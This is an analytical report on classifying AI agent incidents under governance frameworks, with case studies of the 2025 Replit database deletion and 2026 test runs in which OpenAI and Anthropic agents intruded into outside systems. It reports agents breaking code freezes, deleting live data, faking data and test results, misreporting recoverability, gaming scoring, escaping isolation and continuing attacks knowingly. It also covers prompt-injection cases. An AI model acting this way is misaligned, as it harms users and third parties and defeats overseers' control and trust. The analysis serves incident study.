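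Researchers can also test for unintended damage, so testability can't be the whole explanation. *Agent Meltdowns* exposed agents to ordinary errors and recorded how they responded. Such tests are harder to turn into a threshold because the results depend on the task and the agent's permissions.

Accidents by agents probably did not seem urgent in 2023, because an agent that cannot get through a task has few chances to cause damage along the way. According to the UK government's discussion paper, agents of the time often got stuck in loops or failed at crucial steps. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries* (2023) report a similar view from the session on loss of control, that current systems are "relatively easily controlled" because they need human prompting and generally fail at planning over time. Simple oversight is the weakest explanation for the British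 documents, since they use the word "accidental" and include three suitable categories in an annex.

By 2025 that reason no longer held. California enacted SB 53 in September of that year, two months after news broke that Replit's agent had deleted a live database, and the law's list of risks still did not include plain accidents. Habit may partly explain the omission, since misuse and loss of control were by then the standard pair, and the EU had already copied Bletchley's version into its own law.

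## Unintended actions in governance frameworks for AI agents

Most government lists of severe AI risks leave out ordinary accidents. Newer guidance for companies that deploy AI agents treats them as a main concern because an agent can carry out a mistaken action before anyone has checked it. For example, an agent with access to a clinic's calendar can enter a wrong appointment.

An AI agent can take an unintended action only because somebody gave it access. After an agent causes harm, an investigator therefore has to ask both whether the action was wrong and whether the agent had permission to take it. Older categories such as "hallucination" cover only the first question, since a chatbot doesn't need permission to produce text.

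The two answers can differ. The hospital agent has full permission when a misleading folder name leads it to delete appointment records by mistake. An agent that uses an administrator's password to delete files that really are junk is doing something useful, but it isn't authorized to do so.

### The five risks in Singapore's framework

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) has a separate heading for each problem. IMDA is Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, and it wrote the framework as guidance for organizations that build agents or buy them. In MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the country's digital ministry describes it as the first in the world to include a comprehensive guide for companies on deploying agents responsibly. The framework lists five harmful outcomes:

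- *Erroneous actions* are incorrect ones, such as booking an appointment on the wrong date or writing flawed code.
- *Unauthorised actions* fall outside the agent's permitted scope or authority. For example, an agent might go ahead without the human approval that company policy requires.
- *Biased or unfair actions* lead to unfair outcomes, for instance in hiring or in choosing suppliers.
- *Data breaches* expose or alter sensitive data. An attacker may cause one, or the agent may disclose data because it fails to recognise that it is sensitive.
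- *Disruption to connected systems* includes deleting a production codebase or overwhelming an outside service with requests.

The five outcomes overlap because three of them (error, bias and lack of authority) are faults in an action and two (breaches and disruption) are effects of an action. The hospital deletion, for example, is an erroneous action that also disrupts a connected system. IMDA wants organizations to be aware of all five and doesn't ask them to choose one per incident.

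IMDA considers the underlying risks familiar, since agents inherit the flaws of ordinary software and language models, but those flaws show up differently in agents. For example, a hallucination can produce a bad plan, or a call to the right tool with the wrong input.

The word "authority" in the list is ambiguous. Elsewhere in the framework, IMDA uses it as a synonym for an agent's *action-space*, the range of actions the agent can take, which depends mainly on its tools. In that sense, the hospital agent had authority to delete anything on the file server. But IMDA's example of an unauthorised action is a breach of company policy, which an agent can commit with tools it is allowed to use. An agent that ignores a note forbidding deletion without sign-off oversteps its authority in this second sense, even if its technical permissions allow the deletion.

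In May 2026, IMDA clarified the policy sense by adding "explicit human instruction" to the company policies and standard procedures that can require an agent to ask for approval. People could have argued about whether an administrator's note counted as a policy under the January wording, but the note no longer has to count as one.

### Controls for errors and for overstepping

IMDA groups its controls by component and deployment stage and doesn't assign them to particular risks, but many clearly suit one problem better than the other.

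| Stage | More useful against erroneous actions | More useful against unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|
| Setting limits | Make the agent follow a fixed procedure for routine work | Give the agent only the tools and data it needs, and never more permissions than the user who authorises it has |
| Building the agent | Prompt it to summarise its understanding and ask for clarification; require strict formats for tool inputs | Withhold write access to sensitive databases unless the task strictly requires it |
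| Testing | Check that it completes tasks accurately and copes with errors and unusual cases | Check that it follows procedures and asks for approval when it should |
| Monitoring | Flag unusual behaviour, such as too many repeated tool calls | Stop the work and alert a person if it attempts unauthorised access |

Human approval helps with both. IMDA recommends it before irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data. A technician who opened the folder before approving the deletion would save the records, regardless of why the agent chose that folder. However, IMDA warns of alert fatigue and of automation bias, the tendency to trust a system too much because it has been reliable. Someone who has approved 400 harmless deletions this week may approve the next one without looking. The revised framework suggests monitoring how quickly approvers respond and how often they overrule the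 agent.

The revision also gives more weight to how easily an agent can get past a control. IMDA prefers limits that the software enforces to limits written in a prompt. Its advice on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that acts as a personal assistant through chat apps, warns that instructions in a prompt may be bypassed or "forgotten". A note in a folder is weaker still, because the agent may never open it. If the file server refused any deletion without a sign-off code, the records would survive even if an agent overlooked, forgot or defied the note.

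Dayos, a business software company whose practices appear in the revised framework, uses an agent to handle its internal IT requests. To decide what to automate, the company scored each type of request on how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. It doesn't consider the cause of an error in this decision. The agent resolves about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

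This is a sensible way to decide what to automate, because a company has to choose before it knows how its agent will fail. It is much less useful after a failure, when someone has to decide whether to rewrite the instructions or replace the agent.

### Which security risks need an attacker?

In December 2025, OWASP, a non-profit best known for its lists of common software vulnerabilities, published a list of what it considers the most critical security risks facing agents. OWASP worked with more than 100 experts on the list. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, describe it as a response to real incidents.

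Six of the ten entries in OWASP's list of security risks for AI agents can happen without an attacker. OWASP doesn't label its entries by whether they need one, so the answers below are inferred from the launch post and from one-line summaries in TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* and Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI*.

| Entry | What happens | Does it need an attacker? |
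|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent goal hijack | Malicious content changes the agent's objectives | Yes |
| 2. Tool misuse | The agent misuses a legitimate tool because of an ambiguous prompt, excessive privileges or poisoned input | No |
| 3. Identity and privilege abuse | The agent reuses, escalates or leaks access it has inherited, possibly unintentionally | No |
| 4. Supply chain vulnerabilities | A compromised tool, plugin or prompt changes the agent's behaviour | Yes |
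| 5. Unexpected code execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code without isolation or review | No |
| 6. Memory and context poisoning | Corrupted stored information biases later actions | Usually |
| 7. Insecure communication between agents | Someone fakes, intercepts or alters messages | Yes |
| 8. Cascading failures | One fault spreads across agents and tools | No |
| 9. Exploitation of human trust | A confident explanation persuades a person to approve a harmful action | No |
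| 10. Rogue agents | The agent drifts, or someone compromises it, and it acts harmfully beyond its intended scope | No |

The examples in the launch post focus on attacks much more than the entries do. Sotiropoulos and colleagues name an incident for six of the ten entries, and five of those incidents involve an attack or a flaw that an attacker could exploit. Their example of tool misuse is Amazon Q, a coding assistant into which a hacker had inserted instructions to delete users' data. The exception is Replit's deletion of a live database, which they give as an example of rogue agents. A reader who relied on the examples could easily think that tool misuse always starts with a hacker, although an ambiguous prompt can also cause it.

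The hospital deletion would count as tool misuse if a vague instruction or excessive permissions caused it. If the agent had read the note and gone ahead, the deletion would probably belong under rogue agents, since Sotiropoulos and colleagues describe those partly in terms of "self-directed action". That entry also covers agents that a criminal has taken over, which writers on catastrophic risk would not call rogue.

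Listing attacks and accidents together makes some sense, since limiting an agent's permissions helps against both. But other security methods deal only with attacks. IMDA recommends threat modelling, which means working out how an attacker could compromise a system, and "taint tracing", which follows untrusted data through the system. Neither would be likely to reveal the hospital's misleading folder name, because it came from the hospital's own staff.

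Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's products to find weaknesses, published a taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems in April 2025. Sotiropoulos and colleagues note that it refers to OWASP's earlier work on threats. The taxonomy sorts failures into security and safety, and also by whether they are new with agents. Hallucinations and misinterpreted instructions are classed as safety failures and can happen without an attacker. So can some security failures, such as incorrect permissions and "excessive agency", where an agent has more freedom than its job requires. The detailed case study is an attack in which an email plants a false instruction in an assistant's memory and the assistant later forwards private messages.

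The US government has also approached agents mainly through security. In January 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards agency NIST, asked the public for information on securing AI agents. The request covered hostile inputs, tampered models, and models that threaten security without any hostile input, for example through specification gaming. In February the center announced an initiative on agent standards whose subjects include security and identity. Identifying agents also helps in tracing accidents, since a hospital that runs several agents under one shared account may never learn which of them deleted records.

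### Several causes for one incident

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, don't try to assign an incident to one class. They borrow from accident investigation in fields such as aviation, where an investigator may trace a crash from the airline's management to the pilot's last error. They look for three kinds of cause, all of which may be present at once:

- *System factors* stay the same wherever the agent works. They include its training, its standing instructions from the developer, and its scaffolding, the code that connects the model to users and tools.
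- *Contextual factors* belong to the particular job, such as a vague request, a faulty tool or a misleading document.
- *Cognitive errors* are failures in what the agent does with all this. It may overlook something, misunderstand it, make a bad decision, or carry out a good decision badly.

The other two kinds of factor lead to cognitive errors, which come last in the chain. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" only for observable flaws in behaviour, without assuming that an agent has a human-like mind.

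Their case study is EchoLeak, a vulnerability in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. An email containing hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Researchers reported the problem and Microsoft fixed it. OWASP classifies EchoLeak only as goal hijack, whereas Ezell and colleagues find causes of all three kinds. Copilot's scaffolding did not filter out the malicious instructions or stop the data from leaving (system). Copilot had access to an inbox containing an attacker's email (context). Copilot also either failed to tell the hidden command from a genuine request or recognised it as malicious and complied anyway (cognitive), though the public evidence doesn't show which.

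The method also works without an attacker. Ezell and colleagues briefly mention an agent that the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris had asked to connect to his desktop computer, which made changes he had not intended and left the machine unusable. They do not analyse the case, but their factors fit it well. The program around the model let it run commands without approval, the request didn't include an instruction to stop after connecting, Shlegeris had walked away, and the agent made a poor decision to carry on. Each cause suggests a different fix, and the fixes can be combined.

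One drawback is that "cognitive errors" is a very broad group. It includes both doing the intended task badly and doing an undesirable task, such as manipulating a user into buying a product. Much of what Google DeepMind separates into mistakes and misalignment therefore falls into this one group, and an investigator has to look at the subgroups to tell the two apart. Ezell and colleagues would probably not object, because they want categories to help people find corrective actions. They also accept that system and contextual factors can overlap.

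The bigger obstacle is that public incident archives usually lack the evidence investigators need, namely the agent's instructions, its tools' responses and its written reasoning. When Ezell and colleagues wrote their paper, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and some business customers could arrange for none to be stored. A hospital that noticed its missing records in the sixth week might find the logs deleted. Even complete logs may mislead, since a model's written reasoning does not always match how it reached its decision.

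### Misreading a permission and ignoring one

Suppose the note in the hospital folder reads "Do not delete without sign-off from Records", and somebody wrote "signed off" underneath after last year's audit. A confused agent takes this as permission and deletes the folder. An impatient agent understands that the sign-off was only for the audit, but deletes the folder anyway because waiting would leave its job unfinished.

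Under IMDA's definitions, both deletions are unauthorised, because the test is what the agent had authority to do, regardless of what it believed. Both are also erroneous, because the folder held live records. The revised framework mentions misreading a user's intent as a source of risk rather than a type, so the misreading would explain the confused agent's unauthorised action but would not change how the action is classified.

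The distinction between erroneous and unauthorised actions does separate other cases. If the folder had contained only junk, both agents would have overstepped their authority without deleting anything of value. If there had been no note, an agent misled by the folder's name would have made an error without overstepping its authority. But the distinction cannot separate a confused agent from an impatient one, and most people would want to know which it was before using the agent again.

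The factors in Ezell and colleagues' analysis better distinguish the confused agent from the impatient one. The confused agent made an error of understanding because it misinterpreted information, while the impatient agent made an error of decision-making by putting finishing the job ahead of the rule. OWASP's list might also separate them, with the confused agent under tool misuse and the impatient one under rogue agents, but its short descriptions are very open to interpretation.

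IMDA's test is much easier to apply, because an auditor can compare a log of actions with a list of permissions without establishing what an agent understood. It also suits a framework about accountability, because the hospital remains answerable for the missing sign-off in both cases. However, the test only works if somebody has set a rule beforehand. A hospital with no rules about deletion would record fewer unauthorised actions than a careful one, even if its agents deleted more.

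The same difference affects the choice of controls. A file server that requires a valid sign-off would stop both agents. Asking each agent to summarise its understanding before acting would help mainly with the confused one. That agent would report that Records had approved the deletion, and a technician could correct it. The impatient agent could summarise the rule accurately and then break it. Both would fail a test of whether agents ask for approval when they should, but if the hospital then clarified the note, only the confused agent would be likely to pass next time.

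## The 2025 Replit database deletion, classified under each scheme

In July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database despite instructions to change nothing. The case closely resembles the example of the hospital agent that deletes a folder when a note forbids it. But because the Replit case is real, some of the facts needed to classify it are missing.

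The customer was Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, which runs an online community and events for people who start software businesses. He was trying out "vibe coding", in which a user describes a program in ordinary language and an AI system writes it. Fast Company, as quoted in Universidad de Alicante's *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, reported that he was building a front end for a database of business contacts.

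### Nine days of vibe coding

The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025) gives the clearest timeline. On 12 July Lemkin wrote happily about building a prototype in a few hours. By 17 July he had run up over $600 in extra charges and called Replit the most addictive app he had ever used. The next day he complained that the agent kept covering up bugs with fake data and reports, and that it had misreported a unit test (an automatic check on one part of a program).

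Lemkin had put the project under a "code freeze", which meant the agent was to make no more changes without permission. Then he found that the database was gone. It had held 1,206 records on executives and at least 1,196 company profiles, according to SaaStr's account.

The agent told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database, so a rollback (returning the project to an earlier saved state) was impossible. On 19 July he reported that the rollback had worked. He went back to using Replit, and on 20 July the agent broke another freeze in their first exchange of the day.

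Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed in a post quoted by Fortune that a "Replit agent in development deleted data from the production database" and called this unacceptable. Replit began to separate development databases, which programmers use for testing, from production databases, which hold live data. It also promised better rollbacks and a planning mode in which users could talk to the agent without risking their code. According to Replit's current documentation, the two kinds of database run on different infrastructure.

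Some reporters thought the affair was overblown. The Stack wrote that "production" was too grand a word for a pet project Lemkin had built in a hurry, and that Replit had already said in its quick-start guide that a rollback would reverse database changes.

Lemkin was already complaining about fake data before he found the database missing, although some accounts describe that data, which included a database of 4,000 fictional people, as an attempt to hide the deletion. He also said he had told the agent something eleven times in capital letters. SaaStr says these warnings were about the freeze, but The Register quotes the remark straight after mentioning the fictional people, so he may have been telling the agent not to invent data. The eleven warnings are therefore weaker evidence about the deletion than they first appear.

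### The agent's confession

Almost everything published about why the agent acted comes from its own answers to Lemkin, which 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer* quotes at length. The agent said it "panicked" when the database appeared empty and ran `npm run db:push`. It said it thought this would be safe because Drizzle, the software that managed the database's structure, had reported "No changes detected". It admitted that the command violated a directive in the project file replit.md against making changes without explicit permission.

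The agent's explanations are not good evidence of why it deleted the database. A language model asked to explain a past action can write a plausible explanation that doesn't match what produced the action. Lemkin's questions also suggested some of the answers. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, he asked, "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" The agent agreed and listed its failings. When he asked it to rate the severity of its actions, it gave itself 95 out of 100.

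Parts of the agent's confession are doubtful. The agent wrote that it had destroyed "months of work", but Lemkin had been working with it for only nine days. The reported order of events is also odd. If the database was already empty when the agent looked, something else may have emptied it, and a command with no changes to make should not have deleted anything. An earlier command may have done the damage, or the queries may have failed for some other reason and `db:push` then wiped the records. As The Stack points out, Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, so outsiders cannot tell.

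Lemkin and Masad agree that Replit's agent deleted the records and that Lemkin got them back. Masad also acknowledged users' complaints that the agent ignored code freezes. It remains unknown whether the agent overlooked, misunderstood or overrode the freeze in this case.

### Three recorded classifications

Machine-generated labels in the AI Incident Database classify the case as a lack of capability or robustness, caused by AI, unintentional, and occurring after deployment. The database's editors link it to a report from the same month that another coding agent, Google's Gemini CLI, had deleted a user's files.

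The OECD's AI incident monitor has an AI-generated note on the case, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data*, which attributes the harm to the system's "malfunction and misuse". The note does not explain "misuse", and nobody has suggested that Lemkin or an attacker was trying to cause damage. It also wrongly describes the data loss as permanent. That error matters because the note calls the case an incident rather than a hazard based on harm to property and business operations. Lemkin temporarily lost the use of his data, so "incident" is probably still correct, but the harm was much smaller than the note implies. The OECD warns readers not to treat the monitor's information as its official view.

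OWASP uses the case as its example of rogue agents, an entry that Sotiropoulos and colleagues associate with "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action". A later presentation by Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, gives more detail, some of it questionable. The slides refer to the deletion of "Replit's production database", although the data was Lemkin's. They also attribute the deletion to a maintenance task that the agent had hallucinated, but no such task appears in Lemkin's account or the agent's. According to the slides, Masad said that the agent "hid it and lied about it", but in the press reports Lemkin makes that accusation.

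The slides list repeated injections of malicious text, drift in behaviour and compromised components as causes of rogue behaviour. Nobody reported an injection or a compromised component at Replit. Tool misuse, another OWASP entry, seems a better fit because the agent used a legitimate command in an unsafe way. The security company Cycode chooses a third entry, cascading failures, arguing that one wrong action led to invented data and misleading answers. This conflicts with evidence that the agent invented some of the data before that action. Sotiropoulos also defines a cascade as a fault that spreads across linked agents, and the reports describe only one agent.

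### Did the agent know?

These sources contain no classification of the case under the other schemes, so the placements below are this report's own, based on each scheme's definitions. They are also provisional, because little is known about the agent's reasoning.

Google DeepMind's scheme is the hardest to apply. The code freeze favours classifying the deletion as misalignment. If the freeze directive was in replit.md, the agent already had the information it needed to refrain from deleting the database, and an overseer who could read everything available to the agent would have blocked the command.

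One argument for calling the deletion a mistake instead is that the agent may have failed to use the directive, much as the forgetful hospital agent lost track of its note. SaaStr says the deletion came after more than 100 hours of vibe coding, long enough for the agent to lose track of an instruction.

The agent may also have known that the command was forbidden without knowing that it was harmful. It had just seen "No changes detected" and might have expected the command to do nothing. Google DeepMind's definition of a mistake concerns knowledge of harm, so the deletion could still count as a mistake even if the agent knowingly disobeyed an order.

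Finally, the agent may not have known that the database was live. Lemkin had not realised that the preview version of his app shared a database with the live one. The agent called the lost records production data in its later account of the deletion, but this does not show that it knew so beforehand.

On balance, misalignment fits the breach of the freeze better than it fits the loss of the data. The second breach on 20 July makes it less likely that the agent merely misread one file on one occasion, and a recurring tendency to act despite instructions sounds like a flaw in the system. The loss of the data is closer to a mistake if the agent really expected the command to be harmless, and that depends on an uncorroborated confession. Its working notes from just before the command, if it wrote any, would be far more useful. A line such as "the freeze is on, but this is urgent" would favour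 misalignment. (Strictly speaking, Shah and colleagues would not consider the case at all, because the damage was nowhere near severe enough.)

Anthropic uses "reckless" to describe outward behaviour, so the word avoids this difficulty. The agent ignored an explicit limit and did damage, whatever it understood. None of the reports describes power-seeking, since the agent used access it already had.

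### Placements that need less mind-reading

The deletion is easiest to classify under Singapore's framework for AI agents, which IMDA published in January 2026. The command was an unauthorised action because it broke an explicit human instruction. It was also an erroneous action and a disruption to a connected system.

The International AI Safety Report would class the deletion as a malfunction, since neither Replit nor Lemkin intended it. The reliability section is the natural place for it, although, as with the hospital agent's note, the five types of failure there fit an agent that forgot the freeze better than one that overrode it.

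The deletion was not a loss of control in that report's sense. Lemkin could stop using the agent at any time, and it did nothing to prevent him from restoring the data. But his control was limited, because he could not make the agent obey a freeze while he kept using it. This fits deviation, the lowest grade in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, fairly well. Government lists that pair misuse with loss of control have no category for the case, and the harm was far below the thresholds in the California and New York laws.

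The MIT label "lack of capability or robustness" is as debatable here as it was for the reckless hospital agent, which also acted against its users' stated wishes. The label "unintentional" is correct if the agent did not expect to lose the data, but the only direct evidence of what it expected is again what it said later.

In Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside's scheme, the deletion probably fits best under organizational risks. Replit had let an agent reach live data during development and had given users no reliable way to enforce a freeze. Lemkin complained that a company with annual revenue of over $100 million should have had better guardrails. The AI race group fits less well because the reports contain no evidence that competition led Replit to leave the guardrails out, although Lemkin's complaint could imply a rush for growth.

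Critch and Russell's decision tree starts with harm to a whole society, so it does not cover the loss of a single database. It could apply if the same fault had struck many thousands of businesses. Investigators could then disagree about whether one group was mainly accountable for the technology, because Replit's agent ran on two of Anthropic's Claude models, according to The Stack. If Replit was mainly accountable, the classification would next depend on what it expected. Replit advertised software creation for everyone, which suggests that it expected a major impact. Masad mentioned one-click backups "in case the Agent makes a mistake", which shows that the company foresaw errors, but not that it foresaw a substantial risk to society. The most likely classification is therefore Type 3, "worse than expected".

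### The claim that nothing could be restored

The false statement about rollback was a separate event from the deletion and may belong in a different class. It nearly persuaded Lemkin not to attempt a recovery that worked.

SaaStr reports that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups and rollback. If so, the agent lacked the relevant fact, and its claim was what Google DeepMind calls a mistake and the International AI Safety Report calls a hallucination. Replit responded by giving the agent access to the documentation, which fits this explanation.

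However, ignorance does not fully explain the claim, because the agent could have said that it lacked the information but instead invented a confident answer. According to Sotiropoulos's slides, an OpenAI paper found that an emphasis on supplying answers amplifies hallucinations. If training rewards a confident guess over an admission of ignorance, that is a training flaw, which would count towards misalignment under Google DeepMind's broad definition.

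Calling the claim a lie or a cover-up goes further, because it implies the agent knew rollback would work, which nothing in the reports shows. The claim would also have been a poor way to hide the deletion, since it made the damage look worse than it was. An earlier message is better evidence of concealment. The agent had told Lemkin that the database appeared empty and that "something happened" since his last login. This was misleading if the agent had already run the destructive command, but it may not have had a record of the command or may not have connected it with the missing data.

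Before the deletion, the agent also presented fake data and test reports as real. This looks more like misalignment than the rollback claim does, because an agent that makes up records has the information that they are fake. If the agent produced them to satisfy a request for working software, this was also specification gaming, and Hendrycks and colleagues could reasonably classify it as rogue AI.

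Lemkin told Fortune that all AI systems "lie" and that, knowing this, he would now challenge such a claim instead of relying on it. Someone coding his reaction for the MIT repository could reasonably add overreliance, a subdomain not among the recorded labels.

### If the shared database was the cause

SaaStr calls the shared database "the biggest issue" and partly blames itself for not noticing it. Treating this as the cause would change several classifications. In MIT's causal scheme, the responsible entity would become human, and the timing could become before deployment, since people had designed the system that way before Lemkin used it. In Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme, organizational risk would become a much clearer choice. In OWASP's list, the case would move towards identity and privilege abuse, which Sotiropoulos explains as an agent having more authority than it should. In Google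 DeepMind's scheme, there would be a stronger argument for classifying the deletion as a mistake, particularly if the agent took the database for a test copy. The classification in Singapore's framework would stay the same, because the agent would still have broken an instruction.

The shared database explains how a command in development could destroy live records, but not why the agent ran a command during a freeze. That may also be partly due to the product's design. Replit had no planning-only mode, so Lemkin could only discuss the project in a setting where the agent could change it. Replit's planned mode addresses this, although SaaStr doubted that it would truly enforce a freeze.

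Ezell and colleagues' method for analysing incidents suits the case best because it can record all these causes. The shared database and the unenforced freeze were system factors. The apparently empty database and Drizzle's message, if the agent reported them accurately, were contextual factors. Running the command anyway was a cognitive error. Separate databases would have protected the live records whichever cognitive error the agent made, but an agent that ignores a freeze can still break the code.

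In the table, "recorded" means the named organization or its software classified the case. "Applied" means the class follows from the scheme's definitions, but the scheme's authors did not assign it themselves.

| Scheme | Class | Deciding fact | Safeguard implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database, with MIT labels | Recorded: lack of capability or robustness; AI; unintentional; after deployment | The agent failed to follow instructions, with an apparently unexpected result | Better testing before release |
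| The same MIT causal scheme, if the shared database was the cause | Applied: human; unintentional; before deployment | People built the system with one database for testing and live use | Separate databases |
| OECD monitor | Recorded: incident, through "malfunction and misuse" | Harm to data and business, wrongly described as permanent | Backups that users know how to restore |
| OWASP | Recorded: rogue agents | The agent acted against instructions and seemed to conceal it | Monitoring and a reliable way to stop the agent |
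| Google DeepMind: deletion | Applied: misalignment for breaking the freeze; possibly a mistake for losing the data | The freeze was in the agent's instructions, but it may not have foreseen the loss | Oversight that blocks forbidden commands; a safety check before each action |
| Google DeepMind: rollback claim | Applied: probably a mistake | The agent reportedly had no access to the documentation | Access to accurate documentation |
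| International AI Safety Report | Applied: malfunction, under reliability; the rollback claim is a hallucination | Nobody intended the harm, and Lemkin could still stop the agent | Reliability tests and narrower permissions |
| Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside | Applied: organizational risks | An agent in development could reach live data | Several independent layers of protection |
| Critch and Russell | Applied: outside the scheme at this scale; probably Type 3 if widespread | Replit foresaw errors but not, as far as anyone knows, harm to society | Gradual launch and preparation for surprises |
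| Singapore's framework | Applied: unauthorised and erroneous action; disruption to a connected system | The command broke an explicit instruction | A freeze that software enforces; human approval for deletions |
| Ezell and colleagues | Applied: system, contextual and cognitive causes together | The shared database and the agent's decision both contributed | A separate fix for each cause, based on full logs |
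| Government lists of severe risks | Applied: usually none | No attacker, no loss of control and little lasting harm | None specific to the case |

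## The 2026 intrusions by AI agents

Replit's agent destroyed data that it already had permission to change. In 2026, agents being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the systems of outside organizations, sometimes after reasoning that they were not supposed to. These agents were usually trying to pass the test, though their intrusions look much more purposeful than a bad command during a code freeze.

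### Two disclosures in July

OpenAI's case began with ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability in which each task requires an agent to use a known weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden string of text. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the company ran the test without its usual safeguards to measure its models' maximum ability. An internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, caused most of the trouble. GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, also took part. Some of the 898 tasks may be impossible, since 198 have never been solved by any model. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other.

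OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart and off the internet, but they got around both restrictions. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into live systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members from the research organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack.

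The agents' main motive was to learn how the scoring of their tasks worked so that they could fool it, and they hoped to find clues at Hugging Face. They had already worked out the answers, but they believed that a scorer would read the record of their work and fail any agent that had found the answer in the wrong way. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, no such scorer existed, and the agents could have got full marks by just submitting their answers.

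On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations. Anthropic had found the break-ins in six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed after OpenAI's disclosure. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the machines online. Three models were involved, and they reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

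- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs it eventually recognized that the system was real, and it never stopped for that reason.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. It had reasoned that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation.
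- An internal research model broke into one company's application, concluded that the company was real, and stopped.

By September, Anthropic had counted four incidents, all in tests built by the same outside partner. A wider search, in which Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts, found no others as serious.

### What the labels imply about who must act

OpenAI changed its label as it learned more. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called the case a "security incident during model evaluation". On 26 August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) described the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". The technical report also uses "reward hacking", a common name for specification gaming in training and tests. According to the security news site CyberScoop, OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

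OpenAI had good evidence for the wider label. It reviewed the research model's training and found that agents had been rewarded for cheating and for getting into parts of their environment they were not meant to use. Both behaviours had become more common during training, which better network security would not have corrected.

Anthropic judged its incidents to be "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", the harness being the software around a model. It pointed out that OpenAI's agents had forced their way out of a closed environment, while Claude had used a connection that was open by mistake. That distinction is fair, but it doesn't explain why Opus 4.7 kept going. TechSpot later quoted Anthropic as calling the incidents a "failure of operational security" and admitting that its models are not "perfectly aligned".

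The AI-generated entry in OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026) attributes the breaches to a misconfiguration, but also mentions AI systems "escaping test environments". Anthropic had said that Claude did not deliberately try to escape. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) refers to OpenAI's "rogue models". The software developer Simon Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) uses much milder language, treating the intrusion as an accident.

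| Label | Where it appears | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| Security incident | OpenAI, in July | Security staff and the makers of vulnerable software |
| Misconfiguration or operational failure | Anthropic; OECD monitor | The people who build and check tests, including outside partners |
| Reward hacking | OpenAI, in August | The people who design tasks and rewards |
| Misalignment | OpenAI, in August; Wijk and colleagues | The people who train models, and outsiders who can check their work |
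| Rogue models | PBS | Whoever can monitor and stop the agents |
| Accidental attack | Willison | The company that ran the test |
| Loss of control | The International AI Safety Report; California and New York law | Companies with a duty to report, and governments |

Several groups may need to act at once, and OpenAI's plan covers security, monitoring, training and incident response. Calling an incident "misalignment" leaves the most work for outsiders, because few people outside a company can see how it trained a model. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to check whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs and whether the developer's remedies would work. That could take weeks or months. The agreement with OpenAI excluded both questions from the August investigation.

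In October, CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that six METR employees would have access broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's risk assessors. The METR employees may publish findings about incidents without prior approval, subject to limited redactions.

### Did the agents know?

A month before the investigators published their findings, Fortune (2026) published a passage headed "The AI didn't know it was hacking, it was just completing a task". Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

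The transcripts don't support the first half of that heading. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often acknowledged that the attack was outside the scope of their task. One gave "task impossible, peers doing it" as its reasons for continuing. Another refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious, but such refusals were very rare, and no agent tried to alert a human. The check on what agents understood used only 10 to 30 transcripts, though the quotations are hard to interpret any other way.

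The Hugging Face attack is therefore misalignment under Google DeepMind's definitions. It would probably still count as misalignment if the agents had never mentioned the limits, because rewarding the wrong behaviour in training is an intrinsic reason for harm.

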